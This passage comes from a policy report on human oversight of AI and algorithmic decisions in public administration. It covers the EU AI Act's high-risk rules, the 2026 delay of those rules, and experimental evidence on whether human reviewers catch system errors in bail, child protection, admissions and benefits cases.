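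| Authority to stop the whole system | Marta can halt refusals if she sees the same mistake repeatedly | Other people with holiday pay are protected too |
| Records of overrides and samples of decisions | Auditors read 10% of her files, both grants and refusals | They can find the mistake later if everyone missed it |

Marta's training and time probably matter most to Rosa, because nothing on the screen mentions hardship. The authority to stop the system matters most to everyone else, because halting the run prevents the next several hundred refusals, while the override corrects only one.

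Some oversight measures take a lot of staff time. A second independent review doubles the work on each file, so an office that has time for 40 careful reviews a day could complete only 20 decisions. It could reserve the second reviewer for refusals and penalties, which do the most harm. The EDPS also proposes rotating staff between tasks, testing their decisions without the system's help and regularly adding deliberate errors, provided this harms nobody.

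The EDPS wants systems to display a confidence score, which estimates how certain the model is of its output, but this score can mislead. A model could correctly find, with 97% confidence, that $900 exceeds $500 and still be wrong about Rosa's entitlement. Override frequency, another suggested measure, can mislead too. Managers who treat a low figure as proof of a good model may discourage overrides, as some did in Poland, so the rate is useful only alongside an independent check of whether the overrides were correct.

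The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. The EDPS states that it is not designed as a formal test of compliance, so a national benefits office can use it but cannot prove that it meets Article 22 by ticking every item. The EDPS also states that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly, the agency should not put it into use until someone has fixed it.

### Which systems the AI Act treats as high-risk

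The AI Act regulates AI systems themselves as well as the decisions made with them. Under the Act, a provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer is an organisation that uses one. A public authority is normally a deployer, but it is also the provider if it builds its own system. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those intended for uses listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

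A system must count as AI to fall under the Act, which defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce an output. The legislators meant to leave out software that only executes rules written by people. Michigan's fraud program and Robodebt would therefore probably fall outside both the Act and the US memo, although Article 22 could apply to both programs. An agency that writes a harsh rule into its software has fewer obligations under EU law than one that trains a model to apply it.

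The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base classification on the purpose for which the provider intends the system. A person's involvement cannot change that purpose, so it "has no effect on the classification". Human oversight is a duty that follows from a high-risk classification. Under the US hiring memo, by contrast, an official's independent review can take a résumé screening tool out of the high-impact category.

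The provider can still claim an exemption if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people. That should close it to most fraud models, since they typically predict from someone's data whether she is likely to be dishonest. The Commission's examples from benefits offices show where it draws the line:

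| What the AI does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Flags applications that a person then checks for fraud | High-risk, because a flag can bring scrutiny, delay or suspension |
| Sets priorities for home-care services | High-risk |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim | High-risk |
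| Looks up facts in the file, such as the applicant's age | Exempt |
| Summarises medical reports that the case handler must also review | Exempt |
| Translates applications | Exempt |
| Looks for inconsistencies in eligibility decisions that officials have already made | Exempt, if it proposes no outcome in live cases |

The second row settles the question that SCHUFA left open, at least for the AI Act. A model like the Dutch one would be high-risk even though it never decided anything about entitlement. Under the last row, agencies that want to improve oversight can use AI to find offices or officials whose decisions differ from the rest. They can do this without taking on the full set of duties, provided that the AI does not profile the staff.

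The exemption for summaries is the weakest part. It depends on the case handler also reviewing the relevant information in the reports, but she might read only the summary if she is short of time, and she would not know if it left out a diagnosis. The Commission excludes human involvement from the first step of the classification, but the exemption makes it relevant again, so the provider has to predict how a case handler it does not know will work. The US memo has the same problem, which decides far more cases there.

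Providers cannot get around the list by dividing a high-risk system into harmless parts, because the European Commission would assess the parts together, including AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. It also looks at how a provider presents a general-purpose product, so excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help if the marketing promotes them. But governments could exploit the definition of benefits, because the draft excludes tax remission even where it supports people financially. A family could receive the same help as a benefit or as a tax reduction, and only the AI that assesses the benefit would be high-risk.

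The provider classifies the system itself, supervised by a national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act in its member state. The provider must register any system it has exempted, but a July 2026 amendment removed the summary of its grounds for the exemption from the registration entry. Authorities can still demand the full assessment, but outsiders will have less to examine than in the United States, where agencies must publish a justification when they decide that a listed use is not high-impact.

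These guidelines are not law. The European Commission published them on 19 May 2026 as a draft for consultation and notes that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and intended to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Agencies should treat the May text as the best available indication of how regulators will read the Act, but the examples could still change.

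### What the AI Act requires of a public authority

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in 2026, the provider of a high-risk system must enable the people assigned to oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limits, detect unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, decide not to use the output or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The provider can build the means for this into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

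Article 14 is more specific than the US memo's call for "suitable" oversight. A product must let staff disregard its output, so a European version of Australia's aged-care tool would need an override if it counted as AI. Overseers must be able to intervene, but the Act does not require a person to approve each decision. Canada does require this at its higher impact levels. A human on the loop could therefore satisfy Article 14 for a benefits system, but Article 22 of the GDPR would decide whether the benefits office could refuse claims that way.

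Article 26 covers the deployer. An amended text of the Act, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the public authority must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. An office that gives the task to a temporary clerk who may not contradict the model breaks this duty, however good the software is. The authority must also:

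- use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor how it works
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- suspend the system and inform the provider and the regulator if it has reason to think that normal use endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights
- report serious incidents to them immediately
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them

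The reporting duty fills a gap in the US memo. If one city finds that a fraud model wrongly flags people with two surnames and treats this as a serious incident, the provider and the regulator will both learn of it, and other cities that bought the model could benefit. The six-month minimum for keeping logs looks short compared with the cases in earlier sections. Cole first learned of her Michigan debt more than a year after the agency opened her case, and Robodebt's reviews went back years. Other EU or national laws can require a longer period.

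Public authorities must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most of the listed systems. The assessment must cover how and how often the authority will use the system, which groups it will affect and what harm it could do them, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. Rosa's office could ask at this stage whether applicants with two surnames will wait longer. The authority sends the result to the regulator but does not need the regulator's approval.

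The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets authorities reuse parts of the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR already requires. This saves work, but weaknesses in that assessment could carry over into the document that reuses it. The regulation also allows, but does not require, deployers to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. Without such data, an office may be unable to tell whether its model treats an ethnic minority worse.

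Before using a listed system, a public authority must register itself and its use in an EU database, with a summary of its impact assessment. If the provider has not registered the system, the authority may not use it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The Dutch register has no comparable penalty for leaving a system out. Entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public cannot see, although people have the least power to object to these uses.

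Deployers must tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* summarises. Under Article 86, anyone seriously and adversely affected by such a decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right includes decisions that a person made with the AI's help, which the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions may not cover. It would have helped the Dutch parents, who could not find out that a model had selected them.

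An agency can become a provider without intending to. If it buys a general-purpose assistant and sets it up to rank benefit claims, it changes the product's purpose and takes on the provider's duties, including technical documentation and risk management. The original company normally has to provide information and access to help, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A benefits office could therefore have all the provider's duties but be unable to obtain the model's documentation. It should settle access to that documentation in the purchase contract.

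Each member state decides whether, and how far, its regulator can fine public authorities under the AI Act. National equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documents they need, but since July 2026 they have had to request them from the market surveillance authority. They can still ask an agency directly where another law gives them that power.

### The two-person check for biometric identification

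Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, which typically means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" matters because a second check adds much less when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a trained reviewer accepts one wrong match in five. If two reviewers make their mistakes independently, both will accept the same wrong match one time in 25. They will tend to make the same mistakes if the second reviewer sees that the first has confirmed the match, or if both rely on the same blurred image.

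Member states or the EU can drop the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. Authorities in these areas are the most likely to use the technology. A border guard working alone at night may have no colleague to ask, which is a fair reason for some exception. But the law could exempt a whole service, including its well-staffed offices, and the people it identifies would lose a check meant to protect them.

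Police who use AI to search recorded footage for a suspect generally need authorisation within 48 hours from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to court review. They do not need it when they are first identifying a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. This still allows a decision that rests on a match and one other weak reason, as does a similar rule at the US Department of Homeland Security. However, the EU rule is legislation, and officials cannot waive it as they can the department's.

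### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The rules for listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July and in force from 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The headline delay is 16 months, but it is much longer for some public authorities because the amendment also changed the rule on older systems:

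| When the public authority's system first came into use | Duties before the amendment | Duties now |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2026 | By 2 August 2030 | By 2 August 2030 |
| 2 August 2026 to 1 December 2027 | From the first day | By 2 August 2030 |
| From 2 December 2027 | From the first day | From the first day |

If an older system's design changes significantly after the cut-off date, the deadline comes sooner. Otherwise, a fraud model that a city launched in August 2026 can run for four years before the high-risk rules apply, whereas previously they would have applied at once. The legislators also explained that the grace period applies to a product's type and model. If a company sells one copy before December 2027, it can keep selling the same unchanged design afterwards, so an agency that buys it in 2029 might still have until August 2030.

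The timing of the rights is less clear. The amendment postponed the sections of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set the duties of providers and deployers. It did not postpone Article 86 on explanations or the article on registration, which formally apply from August 2026. But both depend on a system being high-risk, and the provision that defines the listed high-risk systems does not apply until December 2027. An agency can therefore argue that nobody can use the right to an explanation until then.

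The amendment also weakened a duty already in force. Since February 2025, organisations had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support staff in developing it, but need not guarantee any particular level. The stricter requirement that overseers of high-risk systems have the necessary competence and training is unchanged, but does not apply until 2027.

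### Was the delay justified?

The legislators said they delayed the rules because the technical standards that providers would use to show compliance were not ready, and some countries had not yet set up the authorities that would supervise providers. If enforcement had begun in August 2026, companies might have spent heavily on their own interpretations of the rules and then had to start again when the standards arrived.

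Critics answered that the delay would harm the people exposed to these systems. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, voiced concern about postponing the core high-risk rules when AI was spreading so fast. The Commission had also caused part of the problem by missing the Act's February 2026 deadline for its classification guidelines, which did not appear even in draft until May.

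The reasons for the postponement are strong for providers and weaker for public authorities. A benefits office does not need a European technical standard to choose competent reviewers, give them authority to override the system, or tell claimants that it uses AI. The amendment nonetheless postponed these duties together with the technical ones. The best defence is that an office cannot follow instructions for use or assess risks from documents that the provider has not yet written. This applies to impact assessments and monitoring but hardly to staffing and notice, for which legislators could have kept the August 2026 date. Guidance on oversight also already exists, including the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

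Until the AI Act applies, the GDPR provides some protection. A benefits office needs a law that allows it to refuse claims automatically, and it must carry out a data protection impact assessment for risky processing. A regulator can order it to stop and, in some member states, fine it. Protection is weakest where an official takes a real part in the decision but is steered by the model's output, because Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply and the AI Act does not yet. Many fraud and triage tools probably work like this, as the Dutch childcare model did.

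The longer grace period for public authorities is the hardest part to defend. Because the standards are late, a system launched in 2026 could not comply on its first day, but if they are ready by December 2027, the delay does not justify giving that system until August 2030. The grace period also gives agencies a reason to launch before the cut-off and leave the design unchanged afterwards. If an agency discovers a bias in its model, a thorough repair could count as a significant change and make all the duties apply early, while a minor adjustment would not.

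## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch a system's errors

The American, Canadian and European rules all rely on human reviewers to catch at least some of a system's mistakes. Researchers have tested whether reviewers do this in studies of students, military cadets, bank staff, civil servants, child protection workers and a judge. In some studies reviewers accepted bad advice, and in others they ignored the advice or overrode it in the wrong cases. Of these groups, child protection workers have performed best so far.

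### Early experiments with risk scores

Many US courts give judges a pretrial risk score, which estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss court or commit a crime if released before trial. Starting in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran laboratory experiments on how people use such scores, mostly with members of the public instead of judges. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, summarises their results and those of other teams. Algorithmic advice could make people's predictions more accurate, but people were bad at judging how accurate the advice was, and they usually departed from it in the wrong cases. They also showed racial bias in how they used it. In later simulations of bail and sentencing decisions, people who saw a score gave more weight to risk and less to the other factors a judge must consider.

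In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether reviewers could correct bad recommendations. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high school students had done in a national maths test. Each participant saw 20 student profiles, each with a recommended result from either a statistical model or another person. For 108 participants the recommendation automatically became the prediction, while the other 184 could change it.

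The people who could change the recommendations did so 63% of the time and made the predictions slightly worse. Their answers missed the true result by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for the unchanged recommendations. They changed 64% of the more accurate recommendations but only 60% of the worst ones, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. They also made smaller changes to the worst recommendations than to the more accurate ones.

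These differences are small, and the design explains part of the failure. Participants saw the same facts as the model and never learned whether they had been right. Nothing in the profiles showed that the worst recommendations were wrong, because a student who does far better than her background suggests has an ordinary profile. Rosa's caseworker, by contrast, has a payslip marked "holiday pay", which the program never considered. The experiment is a fair guide to cases where a reviewer only rereads the system's input.

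### A randomised trial with a judge

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a risk score in real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. It covers 1,891 cases in which a judge chose between releasing someone on a signature and requiring a cash deposit. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, produces scores from the person's age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns them into a recommendation. The judge received the assessment in 948 randomly selected cases and decided without it in the other 943.

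The recommendation had little influence. The judge's decisions differed from it in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 24.5% when the judge had. When they differed, the tool was usually harsher. When the judge saw a recommendation for cash bail, the judge still released the person on a signature bond 48% of the time.

Finding out whether the tool improved the judge's decisions is harder, because nobody learns what a person who had to post cash would have done if released on a signature. Random selection gets around this problem. As a made-up example, suppose each group has 1,000 people, and an unknown number of them, W, would stay out of trouble if released on a signature.

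- Without the tool, the judge releases 700 people, of whom 600 behave well and 100 do not. The judge has wrongly released 100 and wrongly demanded cash from W − 600, so the total number of mistakes is W − 500.
- With the tool, the judge releases 720 people, of whom 610 behave well and 110 do not. The total is 110 + (W − 610), which is also W − 500.

Because people were assigned to the two groups at random, W should be nearly the same in both. The researchers can therefore compare the judge's mistakes with and without the tool, even though they can't count all the mistakes in either group.

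In the real data, which were interim, the tool did not change the judge's error rate. On its own, the tool tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for people who would not have caused trouble. A large language model also did worse than the judge. Giving little weight to a weak tool is good oversight, so the trial is stronger evidence against the tool than against the judge.

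An earlier analysis of the experiment, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found some signs that the tool made the judge more lenient towards women at every risk level and stricter towards men it rated as risky. In a randomised trial of the same tool, described in *Triage Score* (2026), the judge was generally harsher than the tool recommended. When the tool did not recommend release without bail, the judge granted it in only about 5% of cases, whether or not the judge had seen the recommendation. An agency therefore can't assume that its own staff will err in the same direction as another agency's.

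### Civil servants, bank staff and cadets

Reviewers may also accept advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In the experiments in *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, but they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

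The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and did not find this pattern. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for, and any added alertness could fade.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received advice from a fair AI and others from a discriminatory one. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether the AI was fair or discriminatory. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not nationality bias. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination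 and may perpetuate it. A likely reason is that a reviewer sees one applicant at a time, which hides any pattern across applicants.

A study of military cadets is more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, and the participant could switch. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and cadets 3.9%. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate from a statistical model that when the AI was wrong, the public had an 18.2% chance of following it and cadets 8.3%.

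The researchers think the cadets' training and familiarity with AI may explain the difference, though they cannot prove it. Another possibility is that the cadets were better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing, and so had good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and neither group faced any real consequences.

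Both groups also appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure probably overstates their distrust of the AI. The advice should have been correct in about half of the public's 1,592 rounds, so the 718 rejections would mean that people refused correct advice nine times in ten. The count seems more likely to include people who kept their first answer because it was already right.

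Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description was unrelated to the advice's accuracy. A vendor's assurances could influence an agency's reviewers in the same way.

### Child protection and college admissions

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied how child-abuse hotline staff used a risk score when deciding which reports the agency should look into. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it misstated the risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

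In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, that gave some child protection workers a risk tool for deciding which cases to investigate. Hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21%, and the agency's surveillance of Black children also fell. Workers directed investigations towards children in greater danger without mechanically following the tool. Notes from their discussions suggest that the tool drew workers' attention to information it did not contain. Grimon and Mills calculate that workers and the tool together would do better than the tool alone.

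In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues worked with a selective US university on 19,545 real applications. They built two models of similar accuracy that gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, and they chose at random which score admissions officers saw. A better score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers had essays and references that the models did not use. Their independence from the score protected applicants from the arbitrary choice of a model, but it also meant the score added little to admissions decisions.

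Only four of the studies below involved staff making real decisions:

| Study | Who reviewed | Real consequences? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sele and Chugunova | 292 people, mostly students | No, apart from a small bonus | Worst recommendations corrected least |
| *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making* | 1,345 civil servants, after experiments with other participants | No | Stereotypes affected use of advice, but not among the civil servants |
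| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 human resources and banking staff | No | Fair and biased advice followed equally |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | No | Cadets followed wrong advice less often |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | A judge, 1,891 cases | Yes | No change in the error rate |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Child-abuse hotline staff | Yes | Wrong scores followed less often |
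| Grimon and Mills | Child protection workers, sample of 4,681 | Yes | Fewer injury admissions |
| Lee and colleagues | University admissions officers, 19,545 applications | Yes | Choice of score made little difference |

### Why the results differ

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges, recommends separating three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether people decide better when they see its advice. A tool can predict better than judges and still not help them if they disregard it. The review finds that risk tools have so far had at most a modest effect on bail and sentencing, and that judges often override them.

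Much of the variation in results seems to depend on whether reviewers have information that the system lacks. Hotline workers and admissions officers could draw on other information, while the Swiss participants had nothing to check the recommendation against. London police using live facial recognition seem to have been in a similar position to the Swiss participants. According to Green, they judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

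Expertise can lead people to ignore good advice as well as bad. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that experienced forecasters relied on an algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. A reviewer's confidence doesn't show whether her disagreement with a system is justified, because a judge who disregards a weak tool may be as confident as a forecaster who disregards a strong one.

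Reviewers may also apply their discretion unevenly. Lee and colleagues describe research on a bail reform in Kentucky, where judges replaced the recommended conditions with harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. They also describe a study of call screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the share of reports selected for investigation, but the screeners reduced it to 9%.

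### How many wrong decisions get through

Three numbers determine how many of a system's mistakes reach the public: how many cases it handles, how often it is wrong, and what share of the wrong ones reviewers catch. An agency also has to count the correct recommendations that reviewers overturn by mistake. Suppose that Rosa's department has people review every refusal its system recommends, and that they mistakenly overturn 2% of the correct ones. All the figures are invented, including the assumption that reviewers with twice as many cases catch half as many errors:

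| | Careful review | Twice the cases, same staff | More accurate system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended refusals a month | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 500 (5%) | 1,000 (5%) | 100 (1%) |
| Share of these that reviewers catch | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Wrong refusals that get through | 200 | 700 | 40 |
| Correct refusals overturned by mistake | 190 | 380 | 198 |
| Total wrong decisions | 390 | 1,080 | 238 |

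Without review, the totals would be 500, 1,000 and 100. Review lowers the total in the first column, raises it slightly in the second, and more than doubles it in the third. In general, if e is the system's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers catch and f the share of correct recommendations they overturn, review reduces the total only when e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, they must overturn fewer than about 3.2% of correct recommendations when the error rate is 5%, and fewer than about 0.6% when it is 1%.

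Counting every mistake equally is too simple for a benefits office, because a wrong refusal can leave someone without money for rent, while a wrong grant costs the state a payment. In the last column, review saves 60 people from a wrong refusal but causes 198 mistaken grants. A government could reasonably accept that trade, but it should do so knowingly.

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors when a system is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people defer to wrong advice more often when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Reviewers who have approved hundreds of correct outputs in a row probably stop expecting errors.

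### What helps reviewers

The best-supported change is to have reviewers reach their own view before they see the system's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice affected their judgements, particularly when they saw it before making up their own minds. However, *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites earlier research finding that people trust and prefer designs that do not make them decide first. Deciding first also takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the whole job herself. An office without time to do this for every file could do it for refusals or for a random sample.

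More information helps reviewers if it lets them test the output, but explanations of the output often don't. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, including wrong ones, and another in which seeing how a model worked made people worse at noticing its errors. The child protection results suggest that agencies should instead give reviewers documents and facts that the system did not use.

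The evidence on training is mixed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports inconsistent benefits from both training and confidence scores, but better accuracy in some tasks when people had to choose from a short list of answers offered by the system. Green notes that automation bias persists even after people have been trained and explicitly told to check. Practising on known errors, as the European checklist recommends, should at least show reviewers what a mistake looks like and remind them that mistakes happen. The finding about consistently accurate systems offers some indirect support for this, but a direct test in a benefits office would be far more useful.

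Reviewers also need enough time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answer the AI tended to get wrong, or to concentrate on borderline grades. An agency with too few reviewers could do the same if it had first tested the system well enough to know where errors were likely.

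Reviewers need the authority to disagree with a system, but the research does not show how difficult overriding it can be before they stop doing so. The hotline staff overrode wrong scores despite needing a supervisor's approval. Their supervisors may have approved overrides readily, unlike the managers at the Polish job centres who discouraged changes. The hotline study doesn't show how many more errors the staff would have corrected without this requirement.

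Better software can make oversight work more bearable. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the task more interesting, and a tool for sharing examples gave them a sense of community. But they still didn't know whether their corrections made any difference, and changes to the interface could not solve that. The study was small and did not measure how many errors the tutors caught. An agency could easily tell reviewers what happened after they overrode a system and whether it later made the same mistake.

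### Should the law require a human decision?

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and he argues that most of them wrongly assume people can reliably correct algorithms. The requirement therefore gives officials and the public a false sense of security, he writes, and governments adopt tools that they would not trust to work alone. The worked example shows how this could happen. Suppose the department passed over a system that is wrong 5% of the time and bought a cheaper one that is wrong 10% of the time, because people would review its decisions. With the careful reviewers from the first column, the department would issue 580 wrong decisions a month, compared with 500 from the better system with no review.

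Green also thinks that courts have been inconsistent about risk scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But Green argues that a score that never changes a decision is useless, because it can improve decisions only by changing some of them.

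Green also objects that oversight shifts the blame from the people who chose a system to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a wrong face match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Green replies that the chief and the vendors had chosen to use the technology, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time. Better training for detectives would not have made that a good decision.

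Green wants agencies to prove their case before they use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, he would ban outright. For the others, an agency would have to show that the decision suits an algorithm, that the algorithm is trustworthy, and that staff can oversee it. It would test the combination first with lay people and then with practitioners, publish the results, and wait for public review and approval. His answer to how much an algorithm should do depends on two things:

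| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or wholly automated | Mostly or wholly human; algorithm used only where research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mostly or wholly human; algorithm used only where research shows a benefit | Wholly human |

Comparing Rosa's income with the limit would fall in the top left of this table, and considering hardship on the right. Walter (2023) reached a similar view in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act. He proposed testing human oversight and not relying on it if it failed to prevent harm or made matters worse.

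Defenders of oversight can cite the child protection studies, which weaken Green's claim that people cannot oversee these systems. He knew of the hotline study and treated it as an exception. The randomised trial by Grimon and Mills came later and is harder to dismiss, because it measured injuries to children as well as agreement with a tool. Tests on lay people may also mislead agencies, since cadets and experienced forecasters both behaved differently from the public. The value of public approval depends on the information provided, and the officials behind Robodebt left the averaging method out of their proposal to Cabinet. Green could fairly answer that he asks agencies to publish evidence, and that the child protection agency produced the kind he has in mind.

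Others believe that people are entitled to a human decision however well a machine performs. The Montréal Declaration (2018), a widely signed statement of AI ethics quoted by Sele and Chugunova, states that a person should take the final decision wherever it affects someone's life, quality of life or reputation, if time and circumstances permit. The philosopher Reuben Binns, whom Green cites, argues more narrowly that treating people as individuals requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. Experiments on accuracy cannot refute either position, because both concern how the state should treat people. In the Swiss experiment, participants strongly favoured keeping a person in charge, even though their own changes had made the predictions worse. They may not have realised this, or they may have been willing to accept less accurate predictions to keep a person in charge.

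In 2020, the law professor Aziz Huq rejected a general right to a human decision and argued instead for a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. In his view, a person gains little from an official who is less accurate than a program and no easier to question. An agency could meet its legal duties by testing the system thoroughly, explaining its results and correcting its mistakes. The argument works best for decisions that follow a formula, and Green agrees that too much human involvement could make those worse.

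The case for letting a system decide without human review is weaker where the law gives officials discretion. Testing accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with the system's output, and there may be no correct answer to whether $900 of holiday pay should count against Rosa. A low average error rate can't show that anyone considered her circumstances. In the Wisconsin trial, the tool would also have done worse without the judge.

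A right to request human review after an automated decision is a possible compromise, and European law already provides one in some cases. Green objects that this puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, and the low appeal rates in Michigan, the Netherlands and Australia support his objection. It therefore makes more sense to require a human decision wherever the law leaves room for judgement, and to let agencies automate the rest once they have shown that the system works.

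A benefits office could combine the Wisconsin method with the kind of blind check that would suit federal hiring. It would show staff the system's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of its cases and compare how many mistakes they made in each half. If staff made as many mistakes with the recommendation as without it, speed would be the only reason to keep it. If they made more with it, the office should stop showing it.
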